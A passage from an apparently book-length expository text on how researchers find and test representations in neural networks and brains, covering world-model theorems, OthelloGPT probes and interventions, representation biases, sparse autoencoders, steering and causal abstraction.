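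Richens and colleagues present the 2025 result as an answer to Brooks, and conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. The result applies to agents with far more varied goals than Brooks's robots had, and only when the agent sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend it to agents that see only part of what is relevant.

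### Recoverable, present and consulted

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that we can regard even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as implicitly containing a world model. We need to distinguish three ways of having a model, which the example of a taxi driver can illustrate.

Suppose a driver has a card for every pair of addresses in town, listing the turns between them. A stranger could draw a street map from the cards, so a model of the town is *recoverable* from the driver's behaviour. Another driver keeps a map in the glove compartment, so the model is *present* as a separate structure. The map helps explain this driver's routes only if the driver looks at it, in which case the model is *consulted*. If someone moves a bridge on the map, only a driver who consults it will go the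 wrong way as a result.

Richens and colleagues prove only that a model is recoverable. They acknowledge that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. An agent that looked up its actions in an enormous table of goals and histories would satisfy all their assumptions, as the driver with the cards does.

A defender can reply that no real agent could hold such a table. In the experiment's environment, 2,000 probabilities describe everything that can happen, but there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten states. An agent with limited memory that handles all of them has probably found something more compact than a table, and the probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to look for a model inside capable agents, but it isn't part of the proof, and an agent might have found some other shortcut.

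Richens and colleagues go further and say that the model must be encoded in the activations of any such network, since these determine its actions. That is true only of the activations across all the goals that somebody might give it. The researchers recover each probability by comparing the network's responses to many goals. The network does not have to contain, at any single moment, an internal state that corresponds to the whole model, or even to the slipperiness of the ramp.

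All three descriptions are correct for the controller with the running total, even though its model is simple. Anyone can find z and test whether the controller uses it. Doubling z while the room is at its target makes the unit cool as though the sun had become twice as strong. Wentworth's summary M would pass a similar test, because a false note about the rain would lead to a bad bet.

Researchers who look for models inside artificial networks, such as those trained on board games, run the same kind of test. They edit an internal state and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning. According to the 2024 theorem, an agent that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model, so in their view the researchers assume what the test is supposed to establish. But the researchers don't have to assume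 that the network will respond sensibly, because a network that ignored the edit would fail the test. The test's main limitation is practical. Researchers have to find the right state before they can edit it, and a proof that a model can be recovered from behaviour doesn't show where in the network that state is.

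## Artificial networks whose task is fully known

Researchers can check how much of a system's computation a method has found only if they have a complete list of what the system computes. Such a list exists for a machine that engineers designed or a network trained on a task the experimenter made up, but not for an animal's brain.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. They could record from all 3,510 of its transistors and remove any of them, and they treated three games as the chip's behaviours. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one. A lesion study would class those that stopped only Donkey Kong as Donkey Kong transistors, though they do simple jobs such as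 part of an addition. Other transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen but had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But no method revealed the cycle by which an engineer would explain the chip, in which it fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

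Jonas and Kording simulated only the start-up of each game, and these methods may be misleading on a human-designed chip in ways that they aren't on a brain. Networks that learn, like Lehky and Sejnowski's shading network, are a fairer test, because nobody decides in advance how they will do the task.

### One easy feature and one hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to do two unrelated tasks at once. The input was a row of 32 ones and zeros. One output had to copy a particular input, A. The other had to report whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1:

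easy = A,  hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. The hard feature is highly nonlinear. Flipping any one of its four inputs flips the answer, so no single input helps predict it. The networks nevertheless learned both tasks perfectly, even for inputs not in the training data.

The easy feature accounts for much more of the activity in the last hidden layer than the hard one, even though both have the same role there, since each output depends on a weighted sum of that layer's activity. The researchers predicted every unit's activity from the value of one feature, and calculated what share of the layer's total variation (its variance) the predictions captured. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an essay on what the results mean for neuroscience, reports that the share was over 50 per cent for the easy feature and about 5 per cent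 for the hard one.

Both features count as representations even by the strict definition, since the network uses them. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added it to the network's activity or subtracted it. This flipped the network's answers about that feature for every input, and didn't change its answers about the other feature unless the edit was extremely large. Flipping the answers took a smaller edit for the hard feature than for the easy one.

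Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network mastered the easy feature almost at once, and whatever a network learns first tends to take up more of the variance. Oddly, the easy feature's share kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving at the hard task. Training the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. The simplest example is whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. A network might have one unit for "at least one" and another for "both", and subtract the second from the first. Or it might have units for "only X" and "only Y", and add them.

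| X, Y | At least one | Both | Only X | Only Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair of units responds identically to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second pair responds identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1). No formula can therefore turn one pair's activity into the other's. Two networks that always give the same answers can thus have quite different activity.

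The table also shows why a hard feature gets a low score. If the four inputs are equally common, the answer accounts for only a third of the variance in either pair of units. The rest of the variance separates inputs that have the same answer. It is part of how the network does the task, but the measure doesn't count it towards the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tried counting all the variance that depended on the 16 possible patterns of the hard feature's inputs. This alone left a large gap, which disappeared when they also trained the hard feature first.

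### How summaries of activity mislead

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the pattern of activity that accounts for the most variance, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few of these patterns, called components. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two, the inputs formed two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature made no visible difference. They then reduced the network's activity to these two components and ran the rest of the computation. The network still did the easy task perfectly, but it performed at chance on the hard task until they kept at least four components. Training the network on more easy features moved the hard feature into even later components.

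Churchland and colleagues began this way when they found rotations in monkey motor cortex, first reducing their recordings to the six patterns with the most variance. Their analysis would leave out a signal with little variance, even if that signal were essential to a reach, though nothing here suggests that the rotations are wrong.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without having to match their units. For each system, a researcher measures how much the activity differs between every pair of inputs, and then calculates the correlation between the two lists of differences. Suppose that one network has a unit whose activity is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another unit whose activity is 1 or −1 depending on the hard feature. Two simpler networks have only one of these units each. The distances between their responses are:

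| The two inputs differ in | Network with both units | Easy unit only | Hard unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hard feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both features | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |

With one input for each combination of features, there are two pairs of each kind. The network with both units then has a correlation of 0.998 with the easy-only network and −0.44 with the hard-only one. Anyone who relied on RSA would conclude that the network with both units does only the easy task.

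Comparisons between trained networks were equally misleading. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features than like other networks trained on the same hard ones. This matters because neuroscientists use such comparisons to judge how closely an artificial network resembles a brain. Networks of very different designs match brain recordings about equally well, perhaps because they all share the simplest features.

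Researchers often judge a model by whether it predicts one person's brain activity as well as another person's activity does. A related problem is that if two brains compute something hard in incompatible ways, neither brain's activity predicts that part of the other's, so a model can meet the standard without capturing that computation.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

In these networks the hard feature was represented weakly but in a simple format, since a weighted sum could extract it. A system can also compute with information that is not in any simple format. Lampinen and colleagues show this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting them.

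One of the schemes they cite, by van Dijk and colleagues (2010), hides a bit (a 0 or a 1) inside a large number. In a simplified version, the key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt the bit m, one chooses a large number q and a small number r at random and calculates

c = pq + 2r + m

Anyone who knows p can recover the bit by dividing c by p. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. If p is 101, the bit 1 becomes 714 with q = 7 and r = 3, and the bit 0 becomes 1,216 with q = 12 and r = 2. The sum of these two numbers is 1,930, which leaves a remainder of 11. This gives the bit 1, correctly indicating that exactly one of the original bits is 1. Their product is 868,224, which leaves a remainder of 28. This gives the bit 0, correctly indicating that the original bits are not both 1. Addition and multiplication, with a constant 1, are enough to build any logical calculation,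 although the remainders grow at each step and a full scheme has to shrink them again.

All four of the large numbers are even, although two of them stand for 1. Someone who recorded the numbers without knowing p would have great difficulty finding the bits they stand for, but the computer doesn't need p to add and multiply the numbers. So a system may be using information that a researcher fails to decode from it.

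The example also bears on Brette's view that a code needs a reader who knows what its symbols refer to, because the intermediate steps of the encrypted computation need no such reader. Brette could answer that the numbers stand for bits only because somebody holds the key. This seems right for the encrypted computer, whose result is useless until someone decrypts it. A brain, however, has to move muscles, so its results must eventually take a form that muscles respond to. Lampinen and colleagues add that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many purposes, which may be one reason brains and trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

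### How far the claim about variance goes

Lampinen and colleagues don't dismiss the analysis of representations. The features that dominate the variance do affect behaviour, though other features do too. The pattern also has exceptions. In one experiment, ResNets, a common type of image network, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, though colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of training methods also slightly favoured the hard feature. Most of the tasks were artificial, and the experimenters knew every relevant feature in advance. They also accept that "bias" may be the wrong word for the representations themselves, which reflect real differences in how the network computes each feature; the bias is in the conclusions researchers draw from them.

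Decoding avoids part of the problem because a decoder can amplify a weak signal. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Biases*, the journal version of their essay, that noise distorts weak signals most, and that the usual safeguards against overfitting penalise their use. Researchers also have to think of decoding the feature. Interventions share this limitation, since researchers usually rely on other methods to choose what to stimulate or edit. A strong intervention on one feature can also override the others, making that feature look like the only cause.

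It is still unclear whether brains have the same imbalance. The journal version cites a 2025 study by Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, who intervened on a model built to predict neural activity. Components outside the few that best encoded the task drove the model's decisions more reliably than those few did. This fits the warning about variance, though the study tested a model fitted to a brain, not the brain itself.

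### A board inside a network that sees only moves

Board games are richer tasks that are still fully known. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, to continue lists of Othello moves. It received only labels for the squares, not the rules or the layout of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. They trained another network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the full range of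 games was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorised games could not explain the result.

They then fitted probes that used the network's activity to predict what was on each square. Linear probes, which use weighted sums, got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong, not much better than the figure of about 27 per cent for an untrained network. More flexible probes got fewer than 2 per cent wrong.

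Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6 per cent of the time in the best layer. The earlier linear probes had failed because the experimenters described the discs by colour, which made a simple representation look complicated. A disc is black if exactly one of two statements is true: it belongs to the player about to move, or it is White's turn. This is the nonlinear problem in the table above, which a weighted sum can't solve.

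To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activity in every layer. In 1,000 test cases, they compared the network's leading predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.1 with it. Li and colleagues' more laborious edits had worked about as well, even for boards that no legal game could reach.

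Richens and colleagues proved only that a model of the world can be recovered from a capable agent's choices. Here the researchers located a model inside the network and showed that the network uses it. The board state it represents can also be wrong, since the edited network predicts moves that would be legal only on a board different from the real one.

### One board or many local rules

A network that uses a representation of the board may also use shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, they could often read the correct moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may take the shortcut of predicting empty squares. But editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to rely on both the representation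 and the shortcut.

Lin and colleagues (2024) described the network as "a bag of heuristics" after finding neurons that followed local rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such neurons systematically by predicting each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule might be that a square is empty, its diagonal neighbour is "yours" and the square beyond that is "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move.

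They then silenced the neurons that respond to one such pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8 per cent where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do contribute what their rules describe, but in most positions some other mechanism kept the move's probability from falling that far.

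Local rules are compatible with a model of the board. Some of the neurons that Lin and colleagues found update the board after a move, and others read legal moves from it, so the network could use the rules to maintain and apply a single model. A better test is whether the network makes the same predictions after different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The same moves are legal after each sequence, so the predictions should match if the network has a coherent model.

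Vafa and colleagues ran such a test in 2024. A network trained on championship games failed it, as Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics*. It would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. The championship data contain only about 140,000 games, and good players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so a network can do fairly well on this data without representing the board consistently.

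Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on taxi routes through New York, a real version of the taxi driver with a card for every journey. The network almost always gave valid turns, but a map reconstructed from its answers included streets that do not exist, and it performed poorly on detours.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues studied what trained networks carry over to a new task. Othello networks tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it could get squares wrong and still produce a board with the correct legal moves. This is consistent with the accurate probes, because a probe fitted to many games can extract every square even if the network most readily reuses the coarser grouping that its original training required.

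Other evidence favours a shared model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of various designs on Othello. They report that an unsupervised method recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and that the models had learned very similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a model of the board than earlier work had provided. The study shows that the result isn't limited to one design, but Lampinen and colleagues' results make similar features difficult to interpret, and similarity alone doesn't show that a network uses those features.

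*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) has an advantage here because it includes interventions. One network learned several variants of Othello with the same board but different rules. Probes fitted to one variant could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in another, almost as effectively as that variant's own probes. The network used one representation where the games agreed and separate ones only where their rules conflicted. A separate bag of rules for each game would not explain why the edits transfer.

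Even the network trained on random games gets less reliable as a game goes on. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches about 7 per cent by move 58. They also inserted illegal moves and used probes to identify which rule a move had broken. A simpler measure, based only on how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They have not yet tested whether any of these differences affect what the network predicts.

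### Two networks that draw the same skull

Of two networks that behave identically, one may be much better organised internally than the other. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argued this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing among variants. A small network draws each picture by computing each point's colour from its coordinates. In a network that draws a skull, changing one connection opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink.

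Kumar and colleagues trained a second network in the standard way to draw the same skull. The two pictures are almost indistinguishable, but changing the second network's connections distorts its picture in ways that don't correspond to features such as the mouth or eyes. They call this network's representation fractured because it computes related things separately, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

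Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that large networks trained in the standard way often have the same defect, which would make them worse at generalising and at learning new things. So far the direct evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. The idea is plausible because learning order affected the networks in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. Visitors to Picbreeder built their pictures gradually, whereas standard training adjusts every connection towards the finished picture from the start. The Othello results are mixed. The championship network's inconsistent treatment of the same board looks fractured, but the network in *MetaOthello* reuses one representation of the board for several games.

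### Fixed points in recurrent networks

PCA, RSA and most probes treat a network's activity as a set of snapshots. In a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself, each state also helps determine the next. The experimenter knows the equations that govern these changes, whereas researchers studying motor cortex have to infer them from recordings.

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, showed how to analyse such networks by finding their fixed points, the states in which they would stay if the input did not change. If a network obeys dx/dt = F(x), a computer searches for states where

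q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

is zero or very small. This quantity depends on how fast the state is changing. The researcher then calculates whether small deviations from each fixed point grow or shrink.

The single-neuron, one-bit memory from the discussion of the Watt governor has three fixed points: two stable states, where deviations shrink, and a tipping point between them, where deviations grow. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to remember three bits at once and found eight stable states, one for each combination. The fixed points explain why the memories last, but an explanation of why there are eight has to mention the three past inputs that each state records.

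Mante and colleagues (2013) used this method on a problem that decoding had not solved. Monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a field of dots, depending on a cue. Their prefrontal cortex contained information about both, including the one they were supposed to ignore. A recurrent network trained on the same task behaved similarly, and its fixed points lay along a line. The position of the network's state along this line recorded the evidence so far. New evidence pushed the state off the line, and the state then returned in a direction that depended on the cue.

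Suppose the line is the horizontal axis, and a piece of evidence moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the state then moves straight down to (1, 0), the evidence has a lasting effect. If it returns diagonally to (0, 0), the evidence has none. A decoder would find the evidence in the network in both cases, and the dynamics explain why it influences the choice only in the first.

### Same path, different dynamics

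Two networks can also pass through exactly the same states for different reasons. Here are three one-variable networks, each with an input u that makes its state x rise steadily from 0 to 1 in one unit of time t:

| Equation | Input that makes x = t | What is left of a deviation of 0.1 after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −x + u | 1 + t | 0.04 |
| dx/dt = u | 1 | 0.10 |
| dx/dt = x + u | 1 − t | 0.27 |

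PCA, RSA and decoding would not distinguish these networks, but a disturbance gradually decays in the first, persists in the second and grows in the third.

Ostrow and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed *dynamical similarity analysis* to detect such differences. Their method combines each state with several earlier ones and fits a linear rule that predicts what comes next. It then compares the rules instead of the states. If the matrices A and B describe the rules for two systems, the distance between them is the smallest value of

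‖A − CBC⁻¹‖

over all rotations and reflections C. In one test, they used systems with different attractors whose inputs made them follow similar paths, much like those in the table. A standard comparison of shapes failed to separate the systems, but the new method succeeded.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent networks of several designs on the same tasks. The geometry of the networks' activity depended on their design, but the arrangement of their fixed points was much the same. Someone who compared only the geometry would have concluded that the networks solved the tasks differently. Ostrow and colleagues' method correctly grouped such networks together.

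Without noise or some other disturbance, recordings from the three networks in the table would be identical, so no analysis, including a comparison of dynamics, could tell them apart. The original method for comparing dynamics also ignores inputs, so two identical networks can look different if their inputs differ. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues addressed this in *InputDSA* (2025), which estimates the effects of a system's inputs separately from its internal dynamics. This is simplest in an artificial network, where the experimenter supplies the input. In motor cortex, researchers would first need a good estimate of the input, because they still disagree about how much of the activity comes from other brain areas and from the moving arm.

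## Features found inside large language models

Researchers can list what a network trained on Othello or on a made-up task has to compute. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, which learns to continue text of every kind. Researchers therefore search inside the model for *features*, and report finding one for, say, the Golden Gate Bridge. The term comes from the physiology of vision, and the old doubts about feature detectors apply here too.

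### A feature as a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand. Call this list h, and picture it as a point in a space with one axis per number. To say that the model has a feature for a concept usually means that some direction d in this space goes with the concept, so that h lies further along d when the concept is present. If h = (3, 1, 2) and d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, the strength of the feature is

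h·d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the assumption that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Most researchers who speak of features also mean that the model uses these directions, a further claim that needs its own evidence.

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can find its direction with a probe. A simple method is to subtract the average h on inputs without the concept from the average h on inputs with it, as Lampinen and colleagues did for their easy and hard features. Probes can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

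### From curve detectors to superposition

Researchers studying vision networks adopted the language of feature detection first. In 2012 a team at Google trained a network on unlabelled stills from YouTube videos and found a unit that responded to cats' faces. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues argued that features are the basic units of such networks. Their main example was a family of curve detectors. Besides measuring the detectors' tuning, they traced the connections that produced them, found how later units used them, and built similar detectors by setting connections by hand.

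In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The researchers compared such units with the neurons that Quian Quiroga's team had found in people with epilepsy.

Many units had no single, simple description. Olah and colleagues described one that responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A later proposal, *superposition*, explains this by supposing that a network stores more features than it has units. The features then have to share units, which works as long as few of them are active at once. If this is right, studying units one at a time will not isolate the features, and researchers need a way to separate the directions, or patterns of activity across units, that represent them.

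### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a language model's recorded activations. It turns h into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(Wh + b),  ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

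|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term penalises inaccurate copies, the sum penalises active features, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers keep the columns of D at length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the sum by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, along the directions u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). These directions add up to zero, so the activation (2, 0) equals both 2u₁ and 3u₁ + u₂ + u₃. Both sums reproduce the activation exactly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature.

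Superposition can make measurements inaccurate when features occur together. If u₁ and u₂ are both active with strength 1, h is (0.5, 0.87). An encoder that only measured h along each direction would get 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features would appear at half their real strength.

A researcher or another language model labels the autoencoder's features by reading the passages on which each is most active. Physiologists similarly named cells after their best stimulus, but with far fewer stimuli to compare. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages and on photographs of it.

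### Responding, decoding and steering

The weakest evidence for such a label is that the feature is active on the right texts. As with tuning, the passages with the strongest responses may not show everything that activates a feature. A feature can also be inactive on texts that its label covers. David Chanin and colleagues call one form of this absorption. They found that a feature for words beginning with S might not respond to "short" because a more specific feature for that word responded instead.

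Decoding the concept from new texts is somewhat stronger evidence (Level 2 in Baker and colleagues' scheme), but the model may not use the decoded information. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no causal role.

The strongest of the usual tests is an intervention. To remove a feature, a researcher replaces h with h − (h·d)d. In the example above, this gives (0.96, 1, −0.72), which has zero strength along d. To add the feature, which is called steering, the researcher replaces h with h + αd for some number α. Removal tests whether the model's normal behaviour depends on the direction, while steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce a certain output.

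Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This result fits the feature's label well, and the feature's tuning alone did not guarantee it. But the model never produces such extreme activity by itself, which makes it harder to infer what the feature normally does. By contrast, when Newsome and colleagues passed a current through a monkey's visual cortex, the effect was about the same as moving a few more of the dots the monkey was watching.

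### Random networks, simple baselines and repeated runs

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to untrained language models with random connection strengths. The features they found scored about as high on an automated measure of interpretability as those from trained models. This held for models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters.

An autoencoder can find features for particular words even in a random network, because the network still gives different words different activations. One reply to the result is therefore that the measure was too easy to satisfy. Features from trained models more often cover an abstract topic expressed in many different words, but the measure did not reward this. The reply is reasonable, but it means that an interpretable label is not evidence that a model has learned the concept.

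Simpler methods have also done better than autoencoders at tasks people wanted autoencoders for. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested several methods on two of Google's Gemma models. Detection of whether a concept was present was scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Autoencoder features scored about 0.70, while the difference between the model's average activations with and without the concept scored about 0.94. In steering, which a language model graded from 0 to 2, autoencoder features averaged about 0.17, and asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 113 data sets and found that those built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones.

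Dana Arad and colleagues replied in 2025 that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. They distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output, and found that few do both well. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. This result supports using autoencoders for steering, but it counts against labelling features by the passages that activate them. If a feature that responds to a concept usually doesn't promote it, we can learn little about the feature's role from those passages, as Lehky and Sejnowski concluded from their hidden units.

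Another problem is that an autoencoder's features depend on how its training starts. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. They used a newer type of autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. An older type, trained with the penalty described above, was more stable.

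Two different lists of features may describe the same activations equally well. If so, a feature partly reflects how the autoencoder divides up the activations. Anyone who claims that a feature is one of the model's own parts should at least show that it reappears in other training runs of the autoencoder.

### Words a model is ready to produce

Researchers can also find features by starting from the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a method for this called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which record how much each of several quantities changes in response to a small change in each of several others. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's causal effect on the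 model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

For instance, suppose a nudge of 0.1 along some direction raises the log-probability of the word "spider" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in three contexts. The average increase is 0.2, or 2 per unit of nudge, so the direction counts as disposing the model to write "spider".

The Anthropic team calls the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the global neuronal workspace, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). According to their theory, a thought is conscious when the brain makes it widely available for reporting, reasoning and acting, while most processing continues automatically. The Anthropic team argues that the J-space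 has a similar function, making information available for the model to report and use flexibly. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

Because the lens is built on causal effects, it avoids the main weakness of naming a feature after the stimulus that activates it most strongly, but it has other limits. Its average can combine contexts in which a direction promotes a word with others in which it suppresses the word. The effects of small changes may not predict those of large ones. A direction that promotes "spider" isn't necessarily active when, and only when, the model is dealing with spiders. The method may also miss internal states that guide the output without corresponding to any word, as the bump in a fly's compass guides its turns.

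### Adding three numbers

Even a correct list of features would not explain how a model does a task, because it leaves out how the features combine. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) calls for a better account of when one type of system implements another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers one. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Roughly, this means one can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activity so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

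Geiger, Lu and colleagues had explained the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at some location L, then adds z. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), copies the activity at L from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If L holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This procedure is called an *interchange intervention*.

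One swap is not enough. The table shows what the network would output under different hypotheses about L, with a second choice of source for comparison:

| What L contributes to the final sum | Activity copied from (4, 5, 6) | Activity copied from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

With the first source, any pair of numbers gives 12. The definition therefore requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. If they do, L carries information about x + y and the network uses that information as the sum.

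Real language models rarely match one algorithm this closely. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, adds three numbers between 1 and 10. It considers five possible states, in which the model has added none of the numbers, one of the three pairs, or all three. Single algorithms were only partly faithful to the model, so the paper proposes combining them.

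Geiger, Harding and Icard also allow researchers to redescribe a network's activity, which they call a *translation*, before matching it to an algorithm. In their main example, someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find this algorithm in a trained network by looking at groups of units, but they found it after rotating the axes of the activation space.

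This also gives an account of representation. In the algorithm, one variable records whether the two objects in a pair match. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the corresponding part of the network represents whether the objects match if it carries that information, the network uses the information, and the part can be wrong. If the network puts this part in its "same" state when shown two different faces, and then gives the wrong answer, the mistaken state explains the answer.

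Errors make it harder to determine which algorithm a network implements. A network that makes one mistake doesn't perfectly implement the correct algorithm, but it does perfectly implement a strange algorithm with the same mistake built in, and under that description it misrepresents nothing. One reply is that the simpler, correct algorithm may explain more, for example if it predicts what the network will do next, or if the network is part of a larger system that corrects the mistake. On this view, the content of a state depends partly on which description explains best, not on causal structure alone.

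### Any algorithm in any network

The freedom to translate creates a larger problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof has further conditions, chiefly that every layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce every possible output.

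These conditions are enough because h then contains a unique signature of each input. A sufficiently complicated translation can use these signatures to rearrange the space so that every swap produces a state with the required output. In effect, the translation carries out the algorithm, using only the signatures from the network.

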